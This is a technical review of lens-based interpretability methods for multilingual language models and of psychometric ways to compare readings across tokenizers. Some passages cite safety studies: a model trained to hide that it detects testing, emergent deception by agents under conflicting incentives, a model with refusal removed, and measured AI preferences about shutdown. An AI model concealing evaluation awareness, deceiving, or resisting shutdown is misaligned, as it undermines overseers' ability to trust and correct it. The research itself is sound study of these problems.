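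LLM-jp's middle layers favored English before a French answer and Japanese before a Chinese one. Zhong and colleagues infer that a model uses whichever of its main languages is closer to the target. The comparison uses only one model, so differences between vocabularies can't explain the result, but shared spelling might. One of their items is "principle", which is "principe" in French, 原則 in Japanese and 原则 in Chinese. The French and English words begin alike, and the Japanese and Chinese words share their first character. If a tokenizer splits the words after the shared part, the two languages' scores share their first factor. Wendler and colleagues had discarded pairs that overlap with English in this way.

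Another of their examples concerns content more than spelling. When asked in Japanese which month the school year starts in Japan, Llama 2 favors "nine", which fits American schools, until its later layers, where it gives the right answer, 四 ("four", for April). In Swallow, 九 ("nine") appears only at layer 36, and LLM-jp doesn't show this error. If such results held over many questions, they would be better evidence of English influence than the language of the top token, because the two candidate answers differ in meaning.

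### One Japanese word in three vocabularies

The answer in the example from Zhong and colleagues is 音楽 ("music"), and each of its two characters takes three bytes. The word becomes six byte tokens if the vocabulary has neither character, two tokens if it has both characters but not the whole word, and one token if it has the whole word. Zhong and colleagues mention that many Japanese characters in Llama 2 are "represented in Unicode", which presumably means as bytes. Swallow and LLM-jp are more likely than Llama 2 to have the whole word. The splits below are possibilities, and the real tokenizers may differ.

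Suppose that at some middle layer, the English token "music" has a probability of 0.30, the first piece of the Japanese word has 0.50, and each further piece has 0.70 once the model has received the earlier ones.

| Split of 音楽 | Score from the first piece | Product over all pieces |
|---|---|---|
| One token | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Two characters | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Six bytes | 0.50 | 0.08 |

With the product rule, which Zhong and colleagues use, Japanese leads in the first two rows and English in the third. With the first-piece rule, which is close to that of Wendler and colleagues, Japanese leads in all three. If a vocabulary has no single token for 音楽, a chart of top tokens can show at most one of the word's characters or an unreadable byte.

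*LinguaMap* (2026) uses a third rule. It reassembles whole words from the decoded tokens before a language-identification program classifies them, because tokens smaller than a word often fit several languages. This reduces the ambiguity, but the number of tokens in a word still depends on the vocabulary.

### Training data, new rows and the scoring rule

The three models' readings could therefore differ for at least three reasons. Training on Japanese may have changed the hidden states, the explanation Zhong and colleagues favor. Swallow's new unembedding rows can shift probability toward Japanese by themselves. The product rule also gives Llama 2 a lower score whenever it needs more pieces for a word.

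Wendler and colleagues' result limits how much the last two reasons can explain. Llama 2 goes through an English phase even when the Chinese answer is a single token, so that phase does not depend on long spellings. But the result doesn't show how much of the gap between Llama 2 and the other two models is real.

One could estimate this for Swallow by reading its hidden states twice, once with all 43,176 rows and once with only the 32,000 inherited from Llama 2. Splitting the words with Llama 2's tokenizer in the second reading would also equalize the number of pieces. If Swallow still showed much more Japanese than Llama 2, training would be the likely cause. The test would probably understate the effect of training, because Swallow has learned to put probability for Japanese words on the new tokens, which the second reading leaves out.

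Another option is to compare models whose vocabulary did not change. The Swallow team later built a version of Llama 3 without adding any tokens, so applying the lens to both models would avoid the new rows and the difference in spelling.

### A Japanese reasoning study with nearly matched models

*Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (July 2026) comes close to this design. It compares Qwen-3-8B, a Swallow model built from the same base, and CAT-Thinking, which the author trained from that Swallow model to reason in Japanese. All three probably share a vocabulary. The Swallow team's model card for the larger *Qwen3 Swallow 32B RL v0.2* (2026) refers readers to Qwen3's report for tokenizer details. However, tokyotech-llm's card for a medical offshoot, *Medical Qwen3 Swallow 8B*, lists a "Qwen3-Swallow tokenizer" with no explanation of whether it differs from Qwen3's.

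On English science questions, Qwen-3's readings turned to English at an earlier layer than Swallow's, although both models then reasoned in English. If the two models have the same vocabulary, new tokens can't explain the difference. Swallow's extra Japanese training could, but the models' later training also differed, because the Swallow team (2026) started from the base model, before Alibaba had trained it to reason. The study also counts Chinese tokens as non-English, so its measure isn't specific to Japanese.

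Swallow and CAT-Thinking are a closer match, and they differ mainly near the output. In the last six layers, CAT-Thinking's preference for non-English tokens was 0.34 to 0.57 higher than Swallow's on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the task. Between 40% and 70% of depth, the difference was only −0.10 to +0.03. Training changed the language of the written reasoning almost completely but barely changed the middle-layer measure, so a model's middle-layer reading is a poor guide to the language it will write in.

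### From single words to whole sentences

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) studied open-ended writing rather than single answers. They had four models generate 720 sentences each and checked, for every word, whether its English equivalent appeared among the tokens decoded from the hidden states. In Mandarin, the English equivalent appeared for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B. English equivalents appeared often for nouns and verbs, but in the Llama and Aya models they seldom appeared for words such as articles and prepositions.

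Aya, trained on 23 languages, has the lowest figure, and Gemma, trained mainly on English, has the highest. But Mixtral and Llama differ by 14 percentage points in Mandarin, which is not a listed training language for either. The measure also counts only English equivalents, so without a similar count for, say, Spanish, it is hard to know how much of the 41% is specific to English. Words spelled the same in English and the other language, such as "water" in Dutch, can't be assigned to either, and Schut and colleagues mark them separately in their charts.

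*What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* compares the smaller Aya-23-8B with Llama 3.1 8B and Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B, a Llama 2 model with about 20,000 added tokens. It measures the area under each language's probability curve across layers in 54 translation tasks. In English-to-Chinese translation, the readings are mostly English until the end for Llama and Chinese in most layers for Chinese-LLaMA. Aya's readings are also mostly English, but several other languages, including Japanese, appear in layers 20–27. The paper reports that Aya and Llama differ significantly in eight of 13 languages, but it lists only seven.

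The authors interpret the Japanese readings as a sign that Aya draws on related languages. A simpler possibility is that some tokens belong to both Japanese and Chinese, and the authors acknowledge that some overlap probably remains. The source word in this example is also English, so the high probability of English could come partly from the prompt. Comparing the areas across models is even harder because the study skips the normalization, so models with larger hidden states will tend to pass its probability threshold more often.

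### The same hidden states under three instruments

In September 2026, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut published the most direct test of these readings, *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* They applied three methods, including the logit lens and a tuned lens, to the same hidden states, using up to 12 models and 27 languages. For open-ended text, they generated short continuations from the decoded states and used a program to identify the language.

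Their third method doesn't use the unembedding. At each layer, they took the hidden states for texts in each language and fitted a Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud in many dimensions, to each language's states. For a new state $h$, the probability of language $z$ is then

$$q(z) = \frac{\mathcal{N}(h;\mu_z,\Sigma_z)}{\sum_{z'}\mathcal{N}(h;\mu_{z'},\Sigma_{z'})}$$

where $\mu_z$ and $\Sigma_z$ are the center and spread of that language's cloud.

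On exam questions in ten languages other than English, the logit lens gave English much more probability than the other two methods did. The gap was especially large between 50% and 75% of depth in models of moderate multilingual ability, such as Llama 3.1. At those depths, the logit lens still gave English a high probability, while the clouds already favored the language of the question. The methods agreed more closely on average for Apertus, the most multilingual model, but the logit lens and the clouds rarely ranked the same language first for a given state at any point in its training.

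Neither alternative establishes which language the model uses internally. The tuned lens moved probability toward the language of the task, as Wendler and colleagues had predicted. The clouds come from states labeled by the language of the input, so a match with a cloud may reflect traces of the prompt's words or script even if the model is computing something language-neutral. Bayazit and colleagues note that nobody has a ground truth for a model's internal language, so they can show that the methods disagree but not which one is right.

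Gurnee and colleagues got English readings on a Chinese prompt with the Jacobian lens, but this doesn't settle the question, because the language of the lens's readings can change with the text used to fit it.

### Tests that intervene on the model

Researchers can also change a hidden state and observe what the model writes, so the result doesn't depend on decoding the middle layers. Schut and colleagues did this with *steering vectors*, directions added to the hidden state to push the output toward a topic. For example, subtracting the state for "hate" from the state for "love" gives a vector for love. The researchers tested 72 target words in five languages and added a second vector for the desired output language. Vectors computed from English text generally worked best, even when the model was writing in another language and the alternative was a vector from that language.

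They argue that vectors from all languages should work equally well if the representation were universal. The better performance of English vectors is evidence against a fully language-neutral space, but it doesn't show that the states are English. English vectors could also work better because the models represent English text more precisely, so averaging over a few sentences gives a cleaner direction.

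Another of their experiments suggests that languages share content in the hidden states. They mixed the hidden states for "the capital of Canada" in English and in Dutch in varying proportions. Accuracy didn't drop much for the mixtures, though the models tended to answer in English. This would be expected if the state were a sum of one part representing Ottawa and another representing the language.

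In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) separated the two parts by layer. They took the hidden state at the end of a prompt that a model translates well and copied it into the run for a prompt that the model translates badly. The copied state came from either the same sentence in another language or an unrelated sentence.

In Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, copying a state from a prompt that asks for English started to switch the output to English at layers 15–16. At layer 16, a state from a prompt with an unrelated sentence worked just as well as one from a prompt with the right sentence, so the state supplied the language but not the content. From layer 17 on, the right sentence worked better. The same change appeared in a reading test, where copying the state from a correctly answered version of a question gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17, while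 a state from another question left accuracy near chance.

| Model | Output switches to English | Content transfers | Choice between closely related languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 47% of depth | 50% | 71% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 56% | 59% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41% | 44% | 75% |

Qian and Scherrer call the first stage an English default. But their donor prompts asked for English, so the switch may reflect that request. English still has an early advantage, since requests for Chinese or Hindi mostly took effect at layers 22–24 in Gemma. The last column is less certain than the other two because copying switched only about a tenth of Gemma's outputs between closely related languages such as Norwegian and Swedish.

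### Which conclusions survive a change of instrument

The best-supported conclusion is that models settle on a non-English output language in their late layers. The logit lens shows this in Llama 2, and the copying experiments, which don't decode any middle layer, show it in three models with different tokenizers. The exact depth varies between models.

Part of a model's content is probably also shared between languages. The mixed states and the reading test both support this. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) adds further support. It tracked the logit-lens rank of the correct answer to mathematics problems and found a similar progression through the layers in different languages. The answers are numbers, so the measure largely avoids the problem of assigning tokens to languages. The same study found that hidden states for widely used languages resemble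 those for English more closely than those for other languages do. This similarity alone doesn't show that English is the center, because French and German states might resemble each other just as much.

More multilingual training seems to reduce the role of English, but the evidence supports only a broad contrast between Llama 2 and Apertus. In the single-word tests of Bayazit and colleagues, English competed strongly in Llama 2, less in Aya-23 and least in Apertus. The Gaussian-cloud results also differed between Llama 2 and Apertus. When the top language wasn't that of the prompt, it was sometimes English in Llama 2 and almost never in Apertus. But Aya-23 went through a pronounced English phase under this method too, so the results don't show a steady decline from one model to the next.

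Claims about how much English a model uses at a given layer do not hold when the reading method changes. For Llama 3.1, replacing the logit lens with the clouds changes the language read from the third quarter of the network from largely English to largely the language of the question. Bayazit and colleagues found that changing the subject of the questions or the set of languages altered the results much less than changing the method, so repeating a lens study on new prompts would not reveal the problem.

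## Scores built to compare models with different tokenizers

Two studies from 2026 propose scores for comparing models. One counts words from a fixed list in Jacobian-lens readings and measures how well the counts separate dangerous prompts from harmless ones. The other ignores all vocabulary except the possible answers to a question.

### Counting safety words

*Silent Alarm* measures whether a model recognizes a dangerous request before it starts to answer. The dangerous prompts are 313 requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of requests that models should refuse. The control set has 320 harmless prompts that sound alarming, so violent words alone don't distinguish the two sets.

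The researchers fit a Jacobian lens on 100 texts, apply it to the last position of each prompt, and keep the top 100 tokens at every layer. A fixed list sorts English, Chinese and Russian words into six groups. The safety group has 170 entries, such as "illegal" and "cannot", and the compliance group has 47, such as "sure" and "step". The other groups cover evasion, softening, hedging and harm. For each prompt $p$ and group $g$, the researchers count the listed tokens at each layer and add up the counts:

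$$T_g(p) = \sum_\ell c_g(p,\ell)$$

The score is a rank AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a random dangerous prompt has a higher count than a random harmless one:

$$\mathrm{AUC}_g = P\left[T_g(p_{\mathrm{dangerous}}) > T_g(p_{\mathrm{harmless}})\right]$$

Ties count as half. An AUC of 0.5 means the counts don't separate the two sets, and 1 means they separate them perfectly. Qwen3-8B averages 487 safety tokens on dangerous prompts and 50 on harmless ones, with a safety AUC of 0.979.

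The researchers checked the scores against behavior by having each model answer the dangerous prompts and using a separate model to judge which responses were harmful. The table gives 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | Safety AUC | Compliance AUC | Harmful responses | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 (0.969–0.988) | 0.242 (0.210–0.277) | 6.7% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-4B with extra safety training | 0.976 (0.965–0.985) | 0.503 (0.461–0.552) | 34.5% | 0% |
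| Gemma 2 9B | 0.975 (0.965–0.984) | 0.662 (0.614–0.710) | 2.2% | 95.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 (0.961–0.983) | 0.497 (0.455–0.544) | 4.8% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 (0.872–0.922) | 0.597 (0.553–0.644) | 20.4% | 38.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with refusal removed | 0.593 (0.544–0.640) | 0.838 (0.808–0.864) | 90.4% | 0% |

The model with refusal removed has by far the lowest safety AUC and the most harmful responses, as expected. But across all six models, the rank correlation between a higher safety AUC and fewer harmful responses is only 0.37. Leaving out the model with extra safety training raises it to 0.70. That model's training penalized unnecessary refusals, so it typically says a request is illegal and then offers an alternative. *Silent Alarm* argues that the grader mistakes many of these longer answers for harmful instructions. The top four safety AUCs are also too close together for their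 order to mean much.

The researchers also used the score to compare each model with compressed copies of itself, which store the weights in fewer bits. Eight-bit copies differed from the originals by at most 0.011 in safety AUC. Four-bit compression lowered Qwen3-1.7B's AUC by 0.041, yet its share of harmful responses fell slightly, from 20.4% to 18.8%. These comparisons are easier to interpret than those between model families because each model and its copies share a tokenizer.

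### What a rank AUC cancels

*Silent Alarm* argues that AUCs can be compared across tokenizers, depths and levels of vocabulary coverage because an AUC is dimensionless and depends only on the order of the counts. It also describes the AUC as robust to changes in the word list.

The argument works for differences in scale. Gemma 2 9B shows more safety tokens than Qwen3-8B on dangerous prompts (525 against 487) but fewer per layer (12.8 against 13.9), because the lens covers 41 layers of Gemma and 35 of Qwen. Dividing by the number of layers reverses the comparison of counts but leaves both AUCs unchanged. Any other rescaling that preserves the order of a model's prompts also leaves that model's AUC unchanged.

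A tokenizer affects which words can be counted, as well as rescaling the counts. Suppose a score records only whether any listed word appeared, and a sparse list finds a word in 40% of dangerous prompts and 10% of harmless ones. A random dangerous prompt scores higher than a random harmless one with probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and the two tie with probability 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.58. Counting each tie as half, the AUC is 0.36 + 0.29 = 0.65. If a fuller list finds a word in 90% of dangerous prompts and 10% of harmless ones, the same calculation gives 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. The hidden states are the same in both cases, but the fuller list ranks many more dangerous prompts above harmless ones.

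Using different vocabularies can affect the count in the same way as using different word lists. If a listed word is a single token in one model but several fragments in another, it may count in the first and not in the second. Vocabularies can also differ in how many variants of a word they contain, and each variant in the top 100 adds to the count.

An AUC also depends on how noisy the score is. Suppose the trait is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in both sets of prompts, and the means differ by 2. A score without noise has an AUC of 0.92. If the instrument adds independent noise with a variance of 3, the AUC falls to 0.76. So AUCs can be compared without equal intercepts or loadings, but only if the instruments are equally reliable. This requirement is close to that of equal error variances, which distinguishes strict invariance from scalar invariance.

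The evidence for comparability across tokenizers is limited, because five of the six models are Qwen3 variants and only Gemma 2 9B has a different tokenizer. Its safety AUC is nearly the same as Qwen3-8B's, but both are so close to 1 that a difference between the instruments would be hard to detect. Which model scores higher also depends on the number of tokens kept. At each model's best layer, Qwen3-8B leads by 0.955 to 0.921 when the top 5 tokens are kept, the two are tied at 100 tokens, and Gemma leads by 0.989 to 0.985 at 200.

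The compliance scores differ much more, at 0.662 for Gemma and 0.242 for Qwen3-8B. Gemma refuses nearly all the dangerous requests, so its higher score can hardly mean it is more willing to help with them. *Silent Alarm* attributes the higher score to the vocabulary of polite refusals, and warns that the compliance AUC can mislead in comparisons between model families. In psychometric terms, the compliance words show differential item functioning.

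### Changing the word list

*Silent Alarm* reports no test of its claim about the word list. Mosafer (2026) tested it in *From Latent Space to Jacobian Space* while repeating the protocol with new English lists. The main experiments covered four pairs of small models, each with a base model and a version trained to follow instructions. The models had 135 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

Mosafer stored the lens's top tokens and rescored them with 200 random halves of the safety list. The safety AUC changed by as much as 0.37, even though the hidden states, lens and stored tokens were the same. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, with an average AUC of 0.79 against 0.53 for its base model, scored higher than the base model with all 200 half-lists. In the other three pairs, where the averages differed by 0.12 or less, the original order held with only 54 to 109 of the half-lists.

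In Mosafer's early trials, refitting the lens without a fixed random seed also changed the results, with a single checkpoint's AUC ranging from 0.479 to 0.828. The spread was much smaller for most larger models, and other ways of fitting may be more stable, since these lenses were estimated from random samples of directions. But the intervals in *Silent Alarm* come from resampling the prompts, so they don't include variation from the choice of words or the fit of the lens.

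The high scores of larger instruction-tuned models seem to hold with a different word list. Mosafer obtained 0.965 for Gemma 2 9B and 0.954 for a version of Qwen3-4B, close to the values in *Silent Alarm*. The base models' scores differed much more, at 0.582 for Gemma and 0.903 for Qwen. Gemma's base model may be less likely to express danger in words, or it may use words missing from the list, and an AUC doesn't distinguish these explanations. A low score also doesn't show that the hidden states lack the information. Linear probes in the same study detected danger almost perfectly, both in models that refuse and in models that comply.

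Word lists matter in larger models as well. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer when it believes it is being tested, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. They tried to predict the symbol from Jacobian-lens readings taken just before the model started to reason. On real user conversations, one set of words gave an AUC of 0.676 (0.640–0.712). A longer set, scored by subtracting the readings for words about normal deployment from those for words about testing, gave 0.821 (0.790–0.851). On a benchmark of reasoning problems, the figures were 0.542 and 0.777. The hidden states and the lens were the same for both sets, but the scoring rule changed along with the words, so the list alone may not explain the whole difference.

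One response is to fit the list to the model. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) counts words for falsity among the top ten Jacobian-lens tokens of Qwen3-8B and models trained from it. Its list has 15 English terms and 35 Chinese ones, which the researchers collected from the model's own reasoning. The list suits comparisons between versions of Qwen, but most of its terms would probably match nothing on a model with few Chinese tokens. The list in *Silent Alarm* has a similar bias, because it includes only token forms that appeared in readings of the six models, nearly all of them Qwen3.

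### Comparing only the possible answers

*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) examines when researchers can use an open model to explain a closed one. Companies usually don't release the hidden states of commercial models, but some provide the probabilities of a few likely output tokens. The study compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. Its main test was BoolQ, a set of reading questions that the models had to answer with "true" or "false".

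For each question, they calculated the log-odds of the two answers, $\log P(\text{true}) - \log P(\text{false})$, which equals the logit difference when each answer is a single token. To compare final outputs, they added up the probabilities of nine variants of each answer, such as "True" and "TRUE", with and without a leading space.

They then measured agreement between two models as the squared correlation of their log-odds across questions. The median over all pairs was 0.718. They also deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and correlated the resulting changes in log-odds, and the median was 0.451. So models often gave similar answers for different reasons, but much of the gap between the two medians comes from pooling questions with different correct answers. Among questions whose correct answer is "true", the medians are 0.498 for log-odds and 0.428 for changes in log-odds. Among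 those whose correct answer is "false", they are 0.407 and 0.429.

A correlation does not depend on either model's zero point or unit, which is useful here because the units differ widely. Log-odds exceed 30 in absolute value for GPT-4.1 but stay below 10 for Llama 3.1 8B. A correlation can show that two models order the questions similarly, but not that an answer is stronger in one model than in the other.

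### The same score at every layer

Chlenski and colleagues also applied the logit lens to four Qwen2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 BoolQ questions and a single token for each answer. In the first half of the layers, the models' responses to deleted sentences were nearly uncorrelated with each other, with an average squared correlation of at most about 0.08. This average rose sharply between 55% and 70% of the way through the layers and reached about 0.40 at the end.

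As a control, they replaced the true–false direction with a random direction in each model. Agreement in the final layer was still about 0.11, so roughly a quarter of the 0.40 agreement isn't specific to the answers. Another control used contrasts between random words, such as "fun" and "new", and agreement fell with depth.

They repeated the main analysis with tuned lenses trained on separate BoolQ questions, and the choice of lens made no significant difference. They call this check exploratory because it used 100 test questions, one random seed and only some of the layers. Both lenses use the same unembedding, so their agreement can't rule out a bias in it.

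These layerwise results provide less evidence about tokenizers than the number of models suggests. The five models form ten pairs, but six of those pairs consist of two Qwen models with the same tokenizer, so the average over all ten mostly reflects comparisons within one family.

One result shows that the models have different zero points. All five already favor one answer before the first layer has processed anything. Chlenski and colleagues trace the direction and size of this preference to the embedding of the token that marks the start of the model's turn, and they advise treating it as a baseline for each tokenizer rather than as a prediction. Comparing the raw log-odds of two models at an early layer would mainly compare these baselines.

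### What a contrast cancels

A simple model separates the parts of such a score. Let $\theta$ be how strongly the hidden state favors "true" over "false", and write the logits of the two answers in one model as

$$s_{\text{true}} = c + f_{\text{true}} + \tfrac{1}{2}k\theta, \qquad s_{\text{false}} = c + f_{\text{false}} - \tfrac{1}{2}k\theta$$

Here $c$ is anything that raises both logits equally, $f$ is the lens's standing preference for each word, and $k$ is how much the logit difference changes with $\theta$. Subtracting gives

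$$s_{\text{true}} - s_{\text{false}} = (f_{\text{true}} - f_{\text{false}}) + k\theta$$

The common part $c$ cancels, and if the calculation starts from probabilities, so does the total over the rest of the vocabulary. The standing preferences cancel only if the two labels are well matched, for example in length and frequency. "True" and "false" are a much better match than "music" and 音楽 ("music"). Adding up spelling variants can make the labels less well matched. If a vocabulary has single tokens for three variants of "true" but only two of "false", and all five have equal logits, the log-odds are $\log(3/2)$, or about 0.41, in favor of "true".

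The factor $k$ never cancels, so a matched contrast gives two models a common zero point but not a common unit. We can compare the layer at which each model starts to favor the right answer, but not how strongly each favors it.

Subtracting a second time removes the standing preferences even when the labels don't match. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) uses the Jacobian lens to read the logit of "yes" minus that of "no" in 16 pairs of scenarios. A customer is entitled to something in only one scenario of each pair. The difference between the two readings is $k(\theta_1 - \theta_2)$, so any standing preference for "yes" cancels. Comparing such differences across models requires equal loadings but not equal intercepts.

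A contrast also doesn't show whether the model gave either answer much probability. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) applied the logit lens to models that label news items A or B. It calculated confidence over the whole vocabulary and over the two letters alone. On the study's measure of calibration error, the two methods agreed to within about 0.05 for all large effects. In the middle layers, however, the top token was often an ordinary word, so the contrast there may compare two very unlikely letters.

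### Correcting for word frequency

Where no well-matched pair of labels exists, one could estimate the standing preferences from word frequency and subtract them. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, provide a basis for this. In models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia families, they found a direction $d$ that encodes how common each token is:

$$w_v \cdot d \approx \log p_{\text{freq}}(v) + \text{constant}$$

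A normalized final state is then the sum of $\lambda d$ and a remainder at right angles to $d$. The first part adds $\lambda\log p_{\text{freq}}(v)$ to each token's logit, apart from a constant. $\lambda$ tends to be large when the context gives little information about the next token and smaller when it gives more. If one token is 100 times as common as another and $\lambda$ is 0.5, frequency alone puts the common token 2.3 logits ahead, and a correction would subtract this amount.

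Liu and colleagues consider $\lambda$ comparable across model families because it has no unit. As with the AUC, this removes differences of scale, but not every difference in how the models are measured. They count frequencies with each model's own tokenizer, so the same word can have a different frequency in two models. They also use the Pile to approximate every model's training data, which probably works less well for models trained on much more Chinese text than the Pile contains.

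A bigger problem for lens readings is that the method was developed for final states. In early layers, common tokens dominate the top predictions under the tuned lens, but Gupta and colleagues found that most top predictions under the logit lens fall outside the thousand most common tokens. A correction would therefore have to be estimated separately for each lens and layer, and it might remove a real preference for certain tokens at that layer.

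### What each remedy can secure

Using only words that are single tokens in both vocabularies lets both models be scored on the same words, but the models may still use those words differently. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) points out that neither the softmax nor the division in the final normalization affects a word's rank in a Jacobian-lens reading, so comparing ranks removes differences caused by those two steps. Ranking a word only among words that both models share would also remove the influence of the other tokens in each vocabulary.

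| Remedy | Invariance it could secure | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Shared single-token words | Configural | Words that either tokenizer splits, including many outside English |
| Word groups | Configural; metric if the list works equally well in both models | Which word appeared, and any word not on the list |
| Contrast between matched labels | Equal intercepts, but not equal loadings | Whether either label was likely |
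| Ranks and AUC | None of the levels, though AUCs need neither equal intercepts nor equal loadings | The size of differences |
| Frequency correction | Closer intercepts, as a step toward scalar | Any real preference for common words |

None of these remedies ensures equal loadings by itself, so none justifies saying that one model holds a concept twice as strongly as another.

Some of these scores work better in combination. For example, one could replace the 170 safety words in *Silent Alarm* with a contrast between two matched words that are single tokens in both vocabularies, such as "dangerous" and "harmless" if both qualify, and calculate the AUC of that contrast between dangerous and harmless prompts. In the simple model above, the common part $c$ cancels in the contrast. Adding a constant preference or multiplying by a positive $k$ doesn't change the order of the prompts, so neither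 affects the AUC. If the simple model holds, the two AUCs can differ only because the hidden states separate the prompts differently or because one reading is noisier. Two words would probably give a noisier reading than 170, so one would have to measure the noise in each language model, for instance by wording every prompt in several ways.

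## Statistical tests and independent checks that separate model from instrument

No study on arXiv by early December 2026 appears to have formally tested lens readings for measurement invariance, or for differential item functioning, where a word behaves differently in two models that are equal on the trait. Researchers have run such tests only on what models write. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) applies them to questionnaire answers that language models generated for simulated men and women. The fit index hardly changed when the researchers required equal loadings (0.954 to 0.953), but it fell to 0.932 when they also required equal intercepts. Wu and colleagues had found the same problem with intercepts in real mathematics tests.

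The best template for a lens test is *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026), which gave about 100 language models the same questions in several languages. It treated the language versions as the groups and tested whether each item became harder or easier in translation, after allowing for the overall difficulty of the language. The anchors were the quarter of the questions whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages. Compared with English, 48.3% of the remaining school mathematics problems and 31.8% of the questions on academic and professional subjects differed significantly in difficulty. The average shift in the mathematics problems was 1.14 logits, enough to turn a 50% chance of a correct answer into 76% or 24%.

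### Testing one word at a time

A lens version of this test needs a trait that researchers can define without the lens, such as how strongly the hidden state at the end of a prompt represents the answer. It also needs anchors, such as words that form a single token in every vocabulary compared.

Next, one has to match hidden states from the two models that are equal on the trait. Psychometricians often match people by their total test score. Wallin and Huang (2026) point out in *Differential Item Functioning* that the matching score then serves as the anchor, and biased items in it can make the comparison misleading. A total of lens readings would contain the bias being tested for, so the matching score $M$ should come from outside the lens. It could be a probe's score or the effect of copying the state into another prompt.

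One can then fit a logistic regression for each word:

$$\log\frac{P(Y=1)}{P(Y=0)} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 M + \beta_2 G + \beta_3 MG$$

Here $Y$ is 1 if the word is among the lens's top ten tokens and 0 otherwise, and $G$ is 0 for model A and 1 for model B. If the word is equally likely to reach the top ten in both models at any given trait level, $\beta_2$ and $\beta_3$ are zero. A nonzero $\beta_2$ alone means the log-odds of reaching the top ten are higher in one model by the same amount at every trait level. A nonzero $\beta_3$ means the difference changes with the trait level.

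Suppose the four coefficients are −2, 4, −1 and 2. At $M = 0.2$, the word appears in 23% of A's readings and 14% of B's. At $M = 0.5$, it appears in half of each, and at $M = 0.8$, in 77% of A's and 86% of B's. If the states are spread evenly over these levels, the averages for A and B are equal, and the bias shows up only in the interaction term.

The anchors show whether a difference is particular to one word. If $\beta_2$ is about −0.5 for every anchor, either the lens or the outside measure has a different zero point in the two models, and the regression can't distinguish these cases. But if a Japanese word has a $\beta_2$ of −1.5, its reading in model B is still 1 logit lower than the anchors' shift would predict. Wallin and Huang show that shifting the zero point doesn't change such differences between items, provided all the items have the same loading. But the comparison doesn't show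 which of the two items causes the difference.

### Anchors that share a bias

Without a trustworthy outside measure, the results depend on which items the analyst chooses as anchors, the items assumed to be unbiased. Wallin and Huang give an example with five items that favor one group by 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8 logits. If the analyst wrongly uses the last item as the anchor, the five effects become −0.8, −0.8, −0.8, −0.2 and 0, and the group's estimated average on the trait rises by 0.8. The three unbiased items now look biased and the most biased one looks unbiased, yet both versions predict exactly the same answers.

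Several methods avoid choosing anchors in advance by assuming that most items are unbiased. One sets the zero point at the median effect, which is correctly 0 in this example. It fails when most items share a bias. If the effects were 0, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8, the median would be 0.7, and the only unbiased item would appear to be the most biased.

Lenses are likely to produce this second pattern because the anchors, words that are single tokens in every vocabulary, are mostly short, common and English. If one model's unembedding favors English in the middle layers, nearly all the anchors score higher in that model. The model then appears to have a stronger grasp of the answers, and its Japanese words appear biased. Removing suspicious anchors and repeating the analysis doesn't help, because the remaining anchors still set the scale on which the words are compared.

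### Too few models

The regression also needs many cases. *Differential item functioning (DIF) analyses of health-related quality of life instruments* recommends at least 200 respondents per group as a rule of thumb, though 100 can be acceptable for some items. *A Machine Learning Approach to Assess Differential Item Functioning in Psychometric Questionnaires* (Ebrahimi, Bagheri and colleagues, 2021) says the usual estimates may be substantially biased in smaller samples.

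Small samples can also make items look biased. In *Psychometric Alignment*, He-Yueya, Ma and colleagues (2024) simulated two groups answering 50 questions, estimated the questions' difficulties separately for each group, and correlated the two sets of estimates. With 200 respondents per group, the correlation averaged 0.95 when every question worked the same way for both groups and 0.87 when five did not. With 150 per group, it averaged only 0.91 even when every question worked the same way.

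Someone comparing two models can reach 200 cases by writing 200 prompts that call for the same word and taking one hidden state from each. The prompts need different content, because rewordings of one question are not independent cases. The result applies only to those two models. For a claim about tokenizers or model families, each model counts as one case, and TokSuite has only fourteen models. Even with about 100 models, Dhar and colleagues could test only the difficulty of each item. They couldn't find anchors for the loadings, which varied too much between languages.

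### How much of a measured AI preference depends on the instrument

Researchers with only a few models but several instruments can use *generalizability theory*, which divides the variance in a set of scores among the models, the instruments, the items and their combinations. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on the method, distinguishes relative error, which changes the order of the things measured, from absolute error, which also includes shifts that affect all the scores together. Ranking models by depth requires low relative error, while claiming that a model's middle layers give English more than half the probability requires low absolute error.

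*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, August 2026) applied this theory to the preferences that AI models express. The study used answers to prompts rather than readings from layers, but its design would also suit lenses. Hung put 15 outcomes, such as shutdown or the loss of memory between conversations, to eight models through five instruments, five times each. One instrument had the model choose between two outcomes, and another had it predict such a choice. Two more raised the intensity of an outcome step by step, in numbers or in words, until the model stopped accepting it in return for points. The fifth had the model give an exchange rate between outcomes.

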